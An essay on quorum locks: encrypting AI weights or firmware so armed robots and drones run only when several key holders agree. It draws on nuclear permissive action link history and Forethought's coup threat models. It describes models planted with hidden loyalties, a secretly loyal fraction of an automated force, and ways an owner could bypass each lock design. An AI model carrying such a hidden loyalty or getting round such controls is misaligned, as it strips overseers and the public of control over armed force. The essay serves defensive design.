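# Quorum locks on automated force: encrypting AI weights and firmware so that they run only when several key holders agree

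## What a quorum lock is and what it is meant to prevent

A quorum lock lets an automated system run only when several people agree. The designers encrypt the AI model that drives the system, or build its chips to reject any start-up software that lacks a particular digital signature. They then divide the key among a group of people or offices, and at least a set number of them, for instance five out of seven, must act together to unlock the system. Banks have long used two-person rules for vaults, and some owners of cryptocurrency similarly split their signing keys. Some proposals would apply the method to armed robots, drones and automated police, so that no single person could command such a force.

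### Why rulers have needed soldiers to agree

The proposal rests on an observation by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he held that force is always on the side of the governed, so those who govern have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

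In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) made a similar point about modern states. She wrote that a government's superiority in weapons over its citizens has always been absolute, but lasts only while the army and police obey and are willing to use those weapons. In the Hungarian Revolution, the arms changed hands within hours. The one development she thought might change this was "robot soldiers", which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a pushbutton destroy anyone he pleased.

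Political scientists have tried to measure how much soldiers' obedience matters. In an interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Erica Chenoweth credited the theorist Gene Sharp with the idea that people in power depend entirely on the cooperation of others. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) reports that a nonviolent campaign is substantially more likely to succeed if the security forces defect, and it counts soldiers who quietly stand idle as defectors. A later article, *Disaggregating Defection*, describes the evidence that nonviolent protest causes defection as "limited and mixed". It finds that such protest makes large shifts of loyalty more likely, but only for some kinds of disloyalty.

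In October 2025 CAPSAT, an elite army unit in Madagascar, joined protesters in the capital and told other units to refuse to shoot, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). WBHM's *Madagascar’s president flees country in fear for his life after military rebellion* reports that soldiers tried to take over the state broadcaster and that President Andry Rajoelina then confirmed he had left the country. It calls the unit's action an apparent coup. The human check therefore carries its own risk, because soldiers who can refuse a ruler's orders can also replace him.

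### What automation changes

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, argues that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Anyone who wants to stage a coup today has to win over soldiers, and in mature democracies soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. If robot soldiers and other AI systems could replace all these people, they could answer to one person, who would then need nobody's help.

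The argument, which concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, is that trouble is likely even though armies will be cautious and many people will press for machines that obey the law. Military competition pushes towards fast deployment, a war would cut the time for scrutiny, and a head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand that the machines follow his orders. Davidson went further in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, saying that current US law might permit an army to program its robots simply to obey the head of state. There is already interest in automated force. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities.

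A coup does not need the whole army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a contest over expectations. Each officer wants to be on the winning side, so the plotters seize radio stations and public buildings to persuade everyone that the outcome is settled. Davidson thinks that if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough for a coup. A lock that froze most of the force but left a small unlocked part able to act would create the same situation.

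Forethought lists four ways to take power with military AI. The designers may build a command structure that gives one person's orders too much weight, a developer may plant a hidden loyalty in the model, a hacker may seize machines already in service, or someone may build a private force in secret. A quorum lock mainly addresses the flawed command structure. It gives some protection against a hacker who wants to start idle machines, but none against a hidden loyalty in a model that the key holders have properly unlocked, or against a secret force whose builder never installed a lock.

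Forethought proposes that no single individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should either pass through several officials in the normal chain of command or require approval from several high-ranking officials, with possible judicial vetoes. The appendix adds that larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvals, and that autonomous weapons should have a human-controlled off-switch that works even if the model does not behave as its trainers hoped.

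Forethought also wants the model itself trained to refuse unlawful orders, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm that it would refuse. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem with arms control under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, when inspectors told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron signature. A model's weights and code contain no comparable sign of whether it will follow an order it was told to refuse. An inspector can more easily check whether a robot runs without the key holders, though this is a narrower question.

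### Two ways to build the approval step

Forethought's rule specifies who must approve, but not what happens if somebody removes the approval step. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. How hard the approval step is to remove depends on how engineers build it.

Two robots that look identical from outside can enforce officials' approval in different ways. The first stores its model in readable form, and before it moves, its software checks that the officials have approved and halts if they have not. Anyone who controls the software can delete that check, or make it always return "yes", and everything else works as before. The second stores its model as ciphertext, data that looks like random noise to anyone without the key, and it gets the key only when enough officials act. If an engineer deletes the approval step on this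 robot, it still lacks the key and cannot run the model.

The approval step on the second robot is a load-bearing check, meaning that removing it disables the capability. The term comes from construction, where a wall is load-bearing if the roof falls without it.

Requiring more approvers does not by itself make a check hard to bypass. A thief who has stolen the members' signing keys can satisfy any policy that only counts signatures. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for guarding digital assets, therefore adds a "seal" that enough members must compute jointly from secret shares. Stolen signing keys cannot produce the seal, but a program still has to verify it. On a robot, the person the check is meant to restrain may control that program and could then skip both the signature count and the seal.

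Signed firmware is harder to classify. The check is a comparison, so in principle someone can remove it, but if the chip's fixed circuitry makes the comparison, removing it requires defeating the chip.

Even if a model cannot be decrypted without a quorum, the lock restrains only people who do not yet have a decrypted copy. *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026) notes that, with split secrets in general, a party that has rebuilt the secret has full and irrevocable access. Anyone who copies the decrypted model out of an unlocked robot can run it without the key holders' agreement.

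### The vocabulary

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with 100 GB of weights has tens of billions of them, and the program that computes with them is much smaller and often public. Anyone who has the weights in plaintext (unencrypted form) can copy the model and run it. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls what it may do, including which programs it loads next.

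Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and restore data. It is fast enough for very large files, and a 256-bit key is far too long to guess. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. Because public-key methods are slow on large files, engineers usually encrypt the weights with a symmetric data key and encrypt that key with the quorum's public key. The holders then have to unlock only the 32-byte data key, however large the model is.

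A hash is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and if the hash is sound, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature also relies on a key pair. The owner of the private key signs the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this owner signed exactly this file. Signing a model does not encrypt it, so anyone with a copy can still read it.

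A key share is one holder's piece of a split key, and on its own it reveals nothing about the key. The usual way to split a key is Shamir's secret sharing. With two holders, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Together the two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but a line through only one of them could cross the axis at any height. A quorum, or k-of-n, rule extends this to larger groups, so that any k of the n holders can act together but fewer than k cannot.

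An enclave is an isolated region of a processor, meant to keep its contents from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Designers want one because the weights must be decrypted somewhere before the model can run. Before key holders release anything to the enclave, they can ask for attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software it is running.

### An example, and the people it has to withstand

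In a hypothetical example, a government owns 2,000 armed patrol robots. Each robot carries its own encrypted copy of the same 100 GB of model weights so that it can work without a network. The copies total 200 terabytes of ciphertext, which needs no special protection against reading. Seven key holders each have one share of the key, and five must agree for the model to run. Their approval is a lease that expires after 30 days, and the robots stop unless at least five holders renew it.

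The lock differs from the human check that Hume and Arendt described. Soldiers can refuse a particular order when they receive it, but under the lease the key holders approve a month of operation in advance. A ruler also needs the agreement of only five holders, where he once had to keep thousands of soldiers on his side. A shorter lease, or a separate approval for each major order, would make the lock more like the human check, but would also make the force more likely to stop when it is needed.

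A designer has to plan for five kinds of adversary:

- A ruler who owns the hardware. He can have the robots taken apart, dismiss or threaten the holders, and order engineers to find a way round the lock. Most commercial security treats the owner of a machine as the party to protect, so this adversary is unusual and the hardest to stop.
- A few corrupt holders. Up to four of them may pool their shares, and they should learn nothing from doing so. They can still try to deceive or bribe a fifth.
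- Holders who sabotage by refusing. Any three can withhold renewal, since the remaining four fall short of five. They might act for a foreign power in the middle of an invasion.
- An outside thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, who wants the weights, the shares or control of the fleet.
- The engineers who built the system. They had the weights in plaintext when they trained the model, and they wrote the software that creates the key, so they could have kept a copy of either. Forethought regards insiders, especially senior executives, as the most significant security threat inside AI projects.

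### What exists today

Published proposals for quorum locks and working components exist, but two web searches and one search of a preprint server found no armed system in service with a quorum lock on its model or firmware. The searches were worded to find proposals and did not cover the news, so they could easily have missed a secret or little-publicised system.

Of the components, *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) comes closest to the military use. It describes how a quorum can sign instructions to drones, securely even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and measures the method's resource use on small devices. This would stop an outsider from sending false orders to a fleet, but it would not stop an owner who can replace the software that verifies the signatures, because the drone's own model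 remains readable.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard that covers AI weights, calls for two-person control over sensitive operations on models and the keys that protect them. This control can be enforced by cryptographic split knowledge or by "multi-party authorization workflows". Only split knowledge makes the second person's participation technically necessary, because an administrator may be able to edit a workflow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that a legally recorded revocation could trigger a hardware stop in autonomous weapons, but says that control of such weapons is still an unsolved problem.

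Current practice relies mostly on contracts and on suppliers' control of their own servers. The US Defense Department's rejection of Anthropic's contractual limits in February 2026, which Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticised, showed how much such limits depend on the customer's consent. An AI company official quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* said that offering models only through the cloud keeps them out of weapons hardware, because autonomous systems need to run the model on the device. This is a real barrier because the customer never receives the weights, but one company alone controls access. The closest thing to a quorum lock in military use is the permissive action link, a coded lock that someone must open before a US nuclear weapon can be armed.

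## What nuclear permissive action links achieved

The United States has fitted permissive action links (PALs) to its nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The record of what these locks did and for whom is long but uneven, because the designs are secret. Much of the public history comes from *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance. He worked from library books, technical papers from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, and files he requested under freedom-of-information law, and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work inside. The politics are better documented, because most of the main presidential order is now public.

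### American weapons on allied bases

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe but could not, for political reasons, keep an army there large enough to stop one. It relied instead on nuclear weapons, including bombs, artillery shells, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles. By law only the President could authorise their use, but many of the weapons were on other countries' bases, and allied pilots flew some of the aircraft that would drop the bombs.

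Bellovin recalls that American officials did not fully trust the French, that Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other, and that the Soviet Union was extremely afraid of the Germans. Members of Congress pressed for tighter control. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, worried that the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to a National Security Archive briefing that OpEdNews reprinted as *The U S Nuclear Presence*. The Partridge Task Force found the safeguards on weapons under US control adequate, but it recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces and saw a benefit in "permissive links", according to OpEdNews.

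At the time, control of nuclear weapons depended heavily on orders. Commanders of nuclear-armed units were instructed not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. An officer who disobeyed would still have had a working weapon, just as a robot with readable weights still works after someone deletes its approval check.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

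On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160), *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, President John F. Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons that it had sent, or would send, to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. He also told the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, to start urgent research on more advanced locks.

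Kennedy attached a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had set out what such a lock might be for. Wiesner listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to protect the weapons from a single mentally disturbed person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
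4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already dealt, at least in part, with the disturbed individual, and he expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against one. He also expected it to deter troops from using the weapons in their charge without permission. He did not think any available lock could fully protect a seized weapon, because engineers would first have to develop a weapon sure to destroy itself when someone tried to get past the lock. None of the four aims concerns a president who gives an order he should not give.

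The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the cost of five programmes for Kennedy. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on the few allied aircraft per squadron that stood ready for immediate take-off, and the Commission expected to finish it by June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered the US forces' own weapons in Europe, including those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. The Commission estimated that this would cost about $23 million and be complete by August 1964.

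The memorandum also covered who would know the code, which matters more to a quorum lock than the hardware does. Wiesner wrote that officers could hold the numbers "at any echelon of command". If circumstances required it, the American officer guarding the weapon could have the combination himself, and the weapon would then be as ready to fire as it was without a lock. Wiesner meant this to reassure people who feared delay. It also means that a government can install every lock it promised and still leave control where it was, by giving the combinations to the people who already controlled the weapons.

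### Why the generals objected and what won them over

The armed forces strongly opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock would make the weapons less reliable. According to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), senior generals also thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and they took the order as a sign that he distrusted them.

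Wiesner answered the concern about reliability by separating the risk that the lock would break from the risk that the code would not arrive. The equipment was simple, and he believed there was general agreement that it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. He treated a missing code as a problem of communication and management. Any unit that could receive an order to fire could also receive a code, and any kind of control presumably required that such an order could get through.

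His answer works only while communications do. A unit cut off from headquarters with an unlocked weapon can still act on earlier orders or its own judgement, and a lock removes that possibility. Civilians worried about unauthorised use want the lock for that reason, but an officer facing an invasion sees a weapon that will fail when he most needs it. A quorum adds to the officer's worry, because messages must get through from several people instead of one headquarters.

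The generals came to accept the locks because they wanted small nuclear weapons with their forward units. The West German frontier was plainly indefensible against a massive armoured attack, as Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000*, but no government could admit to planning a retreat. Soviet troops might overrun the forward units in the first days, and a lock on each weapon reduced the army's fear that the Soviets would capture and use them, or that a desperate junior officer would fire one without permission.

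Bellovin concludes that the threat was physical capture and that it "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". This is a little too strong, since Wiesner's list includes unauthorised use by American forces in combat. But concerns about capture and allied control clearly decided the political argument. Some officers did worry about their own side. Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, and had feared that Power was unstable, knowing that Power could launch the force. NSAM-160 did not address that risk, because it applied only to weapons assigned to NATO.

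### From combination locks to microprocessors

Under the 1962 programme, bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed in order to arm. Units would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that destroyed their contents if someone tampered with them. The programme had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that infantry might carry close to the front.

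Later generations had longer codes and stricter responses to wrong ones. Public descriptions sort them into lettered categories.

| Type | Code | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | three numbers, later five | blocked access to a part the weapon needed |
| Category A | 4 digits | electromechanical switch for ballistic missiles, with a portable device for entering the code |
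| Category B | 4 digits | newer components; crews could send the code by wire, which suited aircraft |
| Category C | 6 digits | locked up after a limited number of wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | accepted several kinds of code, including one for training and one to disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | disabled the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

The five-number combination is the closest precursor to a quorum lock in this list. Two people could each learn three of the numbers, with the middle one known to both. Neither could open the lock alone without guessing, so this was a rudimentary two-of-two rule. But each person had only two numbers left to guess, whereas a share from Shamir's scheme reveals nothing about the key to its holder.

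According to Bellovin, newer locks contain a microprocessor and respond to separate codes for arming different groups of weapons, disarming, testing and changing the code. Too many wrong entries permanently disable the weapon. He reports that bypassing the early locks was difficult but possible, and that bypassing Category F locks does not appear to be possible.

A six-digit code has only a million possible values, too few for an encryption key, but it is enough here because the weapon counts the attempts. If a lock allowed ten tries, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000. Encrypted weights have no such counter, so anyone who copies the ciphertext can test keys indefinitely on their own computers. At a billion guesses a second, they could try every twelve-digit code in about 17 minutes. A short code therefore needs sealed hardware that counts failures. Without that hardware, the encryption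 needs a full-length key, such as the 256-bit data key.

The short codes are also one reason Bellovin doubts that the locks in service use public-key cryptography. He reports that engineers built a public-key prototype in the late 1980s, but nobody deployed it.

### Thirty-five years to cover the arsenal

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's top priority in March 1963, but progress was slow. In 1974, ten years after Wiesner's target date for finishing the work in Europe, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. In 1981 half of the locks in service were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap. The Navy added a control system to its submarine-launched missiles only after the Cold War, by 1997.

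These dates come from Bellovin's slides, and the public record does not fully explain the delay. Likely causes include the military's objections and the size and variety of the stockpile, which ranged from submarine missiles to weapons too small for the first locks. President Kennedy's order had funding and the highest priority, yet twelve years later some weapons were still unlocked in a part of NATO where two allies were hostile to each other. If quorum locks on an automated army left a similar gap, it might be enough for a coup.

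### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, who later founded the disarmament group Global Zero, said that the unlock code for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, was 00000000 until 1977. Civilian leaders apparently did not know. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that when Blair asked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, about the locks in January 2004, he found that McNamara had believed they were working.

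The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the story was true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on reporting in *Foreign Policy*. Blair (2015) stood by his account. He described a panel in the underground control centres that crews had to set to eight zeros before they turned their launch keys. He wrote that the crews knew the code and knew that the missiles would not accept a launch command without it.

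The two statements may not quite contradict each other. Since no crew ever launched a Minuteman in war, the Air Force could say that nobody had "used" the code even if Blair was right about what the code was. But the Air Force was rebutting Blair, so it probably meant more than that. Blair is the better witness for part of the period because he served as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018) in *Q&A*, and his description is specific, while the published denial is a single sentence. He was not a direct witness to the 1960s, and neither side has published a document that would settle the matter.

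Bellovin accepts that the Minuteman code was all zeros, and it did not surprise him, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction would prevent a launch. But he says that Blair confused two kinds of device. A PAL is part of the weapon and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier, while the Minuteman code belonged to a use-control system, which governs the missile that carries the warhead. So even if Blair is right about the code, his story is not evidence that the PALs in warheads in Europe had trivial codes.

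That distinction does not excuse the Minuteman system, though. In his later account, Bellovin says its purpose was to restrain the officers who would launch the missiles, since their seniors had access to the codes anyway. If every crew knew the code, it restrained none of them. An inspector who examined only the hardware would have found a working lock. To discover the problem, he would have had to ask who knew the code. A five-of-seven quorum lock would fail in the same way if an office kept copies of all seven shares in one safe "in case of emergency", even though its cryptography would look perfect.

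### Three crises over who held the weapons

In April 1961 French generals in Algiers rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle, and France set off a nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara during the rebellion. Bellovin writes that France did this to keep the rebels from taking the bomb. He makes the claim in passing, in a mailing-list post about something else, and the timing alone cannot establish the motive, so the story is plausible but unproven. If it is true, the government had an unlocked device, did not trust the soldiers around it and saw no safe option except to detonate it. A lock might have let de Gaulle leave the device where it was, but only if the code was held in Paris. The rebels were generals, so they would have had any code held at their level.

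The Cyprus crisis of 1974 set two NATO members, Greece and Turkey, against each other while both had American nuclear weapons on their soil. Bellovin reports that there was "apparently" a standoff over the weapons between the army and the air force of one of the two countries, without saying which. Other accounts add that the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, learned during the crisis that many tactical weapons had no locks and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. Fitting the remaining locks took about two more years. The details are thin, but some of the weapons had no locks and nobody used them. The American soldiers who guarded them, the local chain of command, or plain caution must have been enough to prevent their use on that occasion.

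When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. It could not launch the weapons because Russia controlled both the electronic locks and the command system. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is the clearest case of a lock separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, and the separation held for about three years against a government with its own army and engineers. However, nobody can say how much the locks contributed apart from the command system. The locks also do not explain why Ukraine gave up the weapons, though an arsenal it could not fire was presumably easier to part with.

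A state that keeps a locked warhead also keeps the fissile material inside it, which it could try to use, given enough time and skill. Someone who captures a robot with encrypted weights gets the machine but no part of the model. They may still be able to install their own model, which encryption alone does not prevent.

Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority, whether or not the weapon had a lock. Those without locks included the whole American arsenal before the 1960s, the unprotected weapons of 1974 and, it seems, the submarine missiles for most of the Cold War. Because neither group had any known failures, comparing them cannot show what the locks added. Ukraine is better evidence because its government might have wanted to be able to use the weapons there, at least as a bargaining threat, but could not.

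### What the locks left untouched

Where these weapons had locks, the locks served a central authority by keeping allies, thieves, rebels and junior officers from using them. This increased the power of whoever could release the codes. Slocombe, a former US under secretary of defence, finds in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that in every country where anything is known, only the most senior political leadership can authorise use. In the United States this means the President, and Jacobson notes that no Cabinet member can curb his authority to order a strike. According to Bellovin, the President carries a card with codes that authenticate his orders, but air force bases hold the encrypted PAL codes that unlock the weapons.

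US nuclear command focuses on preventing use before the President authorises it, and the permissive action link (PAL) is one of the first barriers, according to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks. The PAL does little after authorisation. According to the same article, the danger of unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when leaders most need to control escalation. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can make people forget a code they have received. A quorum that has released the key to a robot's weights faces the same problem, unless the hardware erases the key when the lease ends.

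Two officers in a Minuteman control centre must agree before they launch, but they check only that the order is genuine. They have no authority to decide whether it is wise, so they do not act as a quorum on whether to launch. If the order is genuine, their duty is to carry it out. They can refuse, but then it is their refusal and not the lock that stops the launch. Blair (2018) argued in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that only major changes to the procedure would constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause.

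In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their speculative options is a weapon built so that it can respond to aggression but cannot strike first. They cite PALs as a precedent for states limiting their own weapons, with the same caveat that a PAL constrains individuals from launching a weapon but not the military as a whole. They still take the locks as support for the idea that "credibly locking certain weapons is feasible".

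PALs are much better evidence that a quorum lock can be built than that a government would accept one. Patell and Guest need a lock that would bind an entire state. A quorum lock against a coup doesn't have to do that, because the state can still use its force when enough officials agree, but it must bind the person at the top, which a PAL does not. In principle the same hardware could do this. Wiesner wrote that any echelon of command can hold the numbers, so a court or a legislature could too, and the five-number combination showed that two people can share a code. But governments bought the locks to strengthen their own control, and no published account describes a government using them to give other people a veto.

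In 1971 the United States offered the Soviet Union permissive action link technology, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would endanger Americans too. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB (the security service) and a political officer. This was closer to a quorum than the American arrangement, since the three came from separate organisations with reasons to distrust one another. Later reports also describe a two-of-three rule for codes. However, all three organisations answered to the same party leadership, so they could catch a disloyal officer but not stop the leadership. The Soviets must have added electronic locks later, since the missiles in Ukraine had them.

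The Americans who built the PAL also had an advantage that the designer of a quorum lock lacks, because the owner of the weapons wanted the lock to work. The PAL was meant to stop someone who had captured a weapon. The government owned the weapons, employed the laboratories that made the locks and could order new ones at any time, so a president who found a lock in his way could have had engineers replace it. A quorum lock has to hold even against a leader who controls the weapons and the engineers.

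## Placing the lock so that removing it disables the system

Removing a lock disables the system only if the lock is built into a part the system cannot work without, so the designer first has to find that part. Engineers who protect nuclear weapons against accidents have faced a similar problem since the late 1960s, and they have published far more about their solution than anyone has about permissive action links.

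### How a warhead stays inert in an accident

Many early safety switches in American bombs closed when a small motor received 28 volts from the aircraft, which was supposed to happen only when the crew armed the bomb. The Sandia engineer Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a loose wire in a crash could supply the same voltage. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety devices on one of the bombs. The fourth, a low-voltage switch still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives.

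In the late 1960s Sandia formed a safety group that tested how weapon parts behaved in fires and impacts. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and a knock or a stray signal could close a switch. The group could not predict what every wire would do in every accident, so it proposed a design in which safety depends on a few parts that behave predictably.

In this design, a barrier around the parts needed for detonation keeps electrical energy out. The only path through it is a strong link, a switch built to survive heat, shock and high voltage. The switch lets energy pass only after receiving a particular pattern of pulses, called the unique signal. Modern weapons have two independent strong links, according to the Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*. One needs a signal that shows human intent. The weapon does not store this signal, so a person must enter it.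 The other link needs a signal that often comes from sensors once they detect the expected flight path.

Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the signal to a maze with no way back. Each pulse is one of two types, like a left or a right turn, and one wrong turn locks the switch in its safe position. Bellovin gives the length as 24 bits, so there are about 16.8 million possible sequences, and an accident has one chance to produce the right one. Accidental signals are not truly random, because a short circuit may repeat the same pulse, so the engineers chose patterns that such faults are even less likely to produce than a random source. The wiring between the crew's input device and the strong link then needs no special design for accidents, as long as nothing along it stores the pattern.

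No barrier survives every fire, so the design also includes a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate. Engineers make it fail well before the strong link or the barrier does, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time a fire breaches the barrier. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel head does.

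The numerical targets date from 1968, when Carl Walske, a senior defence official, set them out in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. They apply today in nearly the same form:

- In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
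- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

According to Wolfgang, engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts to verify a failure rate of one in a million, far more parts than the weapons would need. So they combine separate safety systems instead. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand accidents together fail once in a million, but only if no single cause can defeat both. Weaver warns that this independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

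### Accidents and deliberate misuse

A strong link keeps lightning and burning wires from detonating a weapon, but it does not stop a person who wants to detonate it. Spray and Cooper write that the pattern of the unique signal is usually unclassified, and that the strong link typically has a copy of it in the shape of its steel teeth. Anyone who took one apart could read the pattern, but that does not matter for safety, which is about preventing accidental detonation.

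The Department of Defense deals with deliberate misuse separately, as "use control." Its measures include a command that disables a warhead without an explosion, an active protection system that damages or destroys critical parts when it senses someone trying to reach them, and the permissive action link. Not every weapon has all of these. Bellovin found some evidence that permissive action links reuse the mechanism of the strong link, including the way it locks up after an error. If so, the main difference is that the permissive action link's code is secret.

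Encrypting the model protects an automated force against accidental starts as well as unauthorised ones. A software fault could set an approval flag to "yes", but no fault will produce a 256-bit key by chance. Encryption does not stop a robot that the key holders have properly unlocked from mistaking a farmer for a soldier. Preventing that requires ordinary safety engineering.

### The path that every use must take

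Bellovin drew a lesson for computer security from the literature on strong links: "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it." He noticed that weapon designers concentrate on one self-contained module, which they can analyse thoroughly and which does its job whatever the rest of the weapon does. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and computer scientists try to keep it small for the same reason.

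The module has to interrupt something that every weapon of its class needs. Bellovin considered several candidates, including the timing information for the explosives and the weapon's internal software. Several of his sources hinted that the lock interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators, without which the weapon cannot fire. He added that the vital secret must not be inside the module, so that an attacker who takes it apart cannot learn how to arm the weapon. The unique signal does not meet this condition. These inferences are more useful as design advice than as a description of real locks.

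A robot's mandatory path depends on what the designer wants to control. An AI model can't run without its weights, so a lock on them covers every use of that model. But the motors and the gun would also respond to a different model or to a person with a remote control. To block those uses too, the designer needs a chip that won't run unsigned start-up software, or a lock on the weapon's firing circuit.

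### Four places to put the lock

Suppose the owner of the 2,000 patrol robots wants to use them without the five approvals. He can open the robots, read their storage and replace their software.

An approval check in software is the weakest choice, because the owner can delete it across the whole fleet with one update. *OML* (Cheng, 2025), a talk about publishing AI models while keeping control of their use, begins with such a design and rejects it for that reason. The designer can scramble the program to hide the check, but Cheng concedes that this only makes the check harder to find. This would not delay a government for long, since it could employ the people who did the scrambling.

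If the robots obey only signed commands, each robot stores the quorum's public key and checks every order against it. The owner cannot forge an order, but he can replace the stored key with his own or delete the check. If fixed circuits in the chip perform the check, he can still bypass them by copying the unencrypted weights to another computer. For a fleet of 2,000 robots, he would have to fit 2,000 new computers, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide, but he could do it without the quorum's approval.

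If the robots store the weights only as ciphertext, the owner must obtain five key shares, find a readable copy of the weights somewhere else, or train another model. The design meets both of Bellovin's conditions for this model, because nothing can run without the weights and the key is stored elsewhere. Its weakness is that ordinary processors can compute only with readable weights. Cheng describes a version that decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, so the key holders must trust the chip's manufacturer.

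The designer can keep the weights encrypted even while the robot uses them, through homomorphic encryption, which does arithmetic on encrypted numbers and gives an encrypted result. Even an owner who records everything inside the robot never sees the weights. He can still collect shares, train another model or try to imitate the locked one. Cheng argues that someone who can get unlimited authorised answers from a model can reconstruct what it does, so its controllers have to limit how many answers they release.

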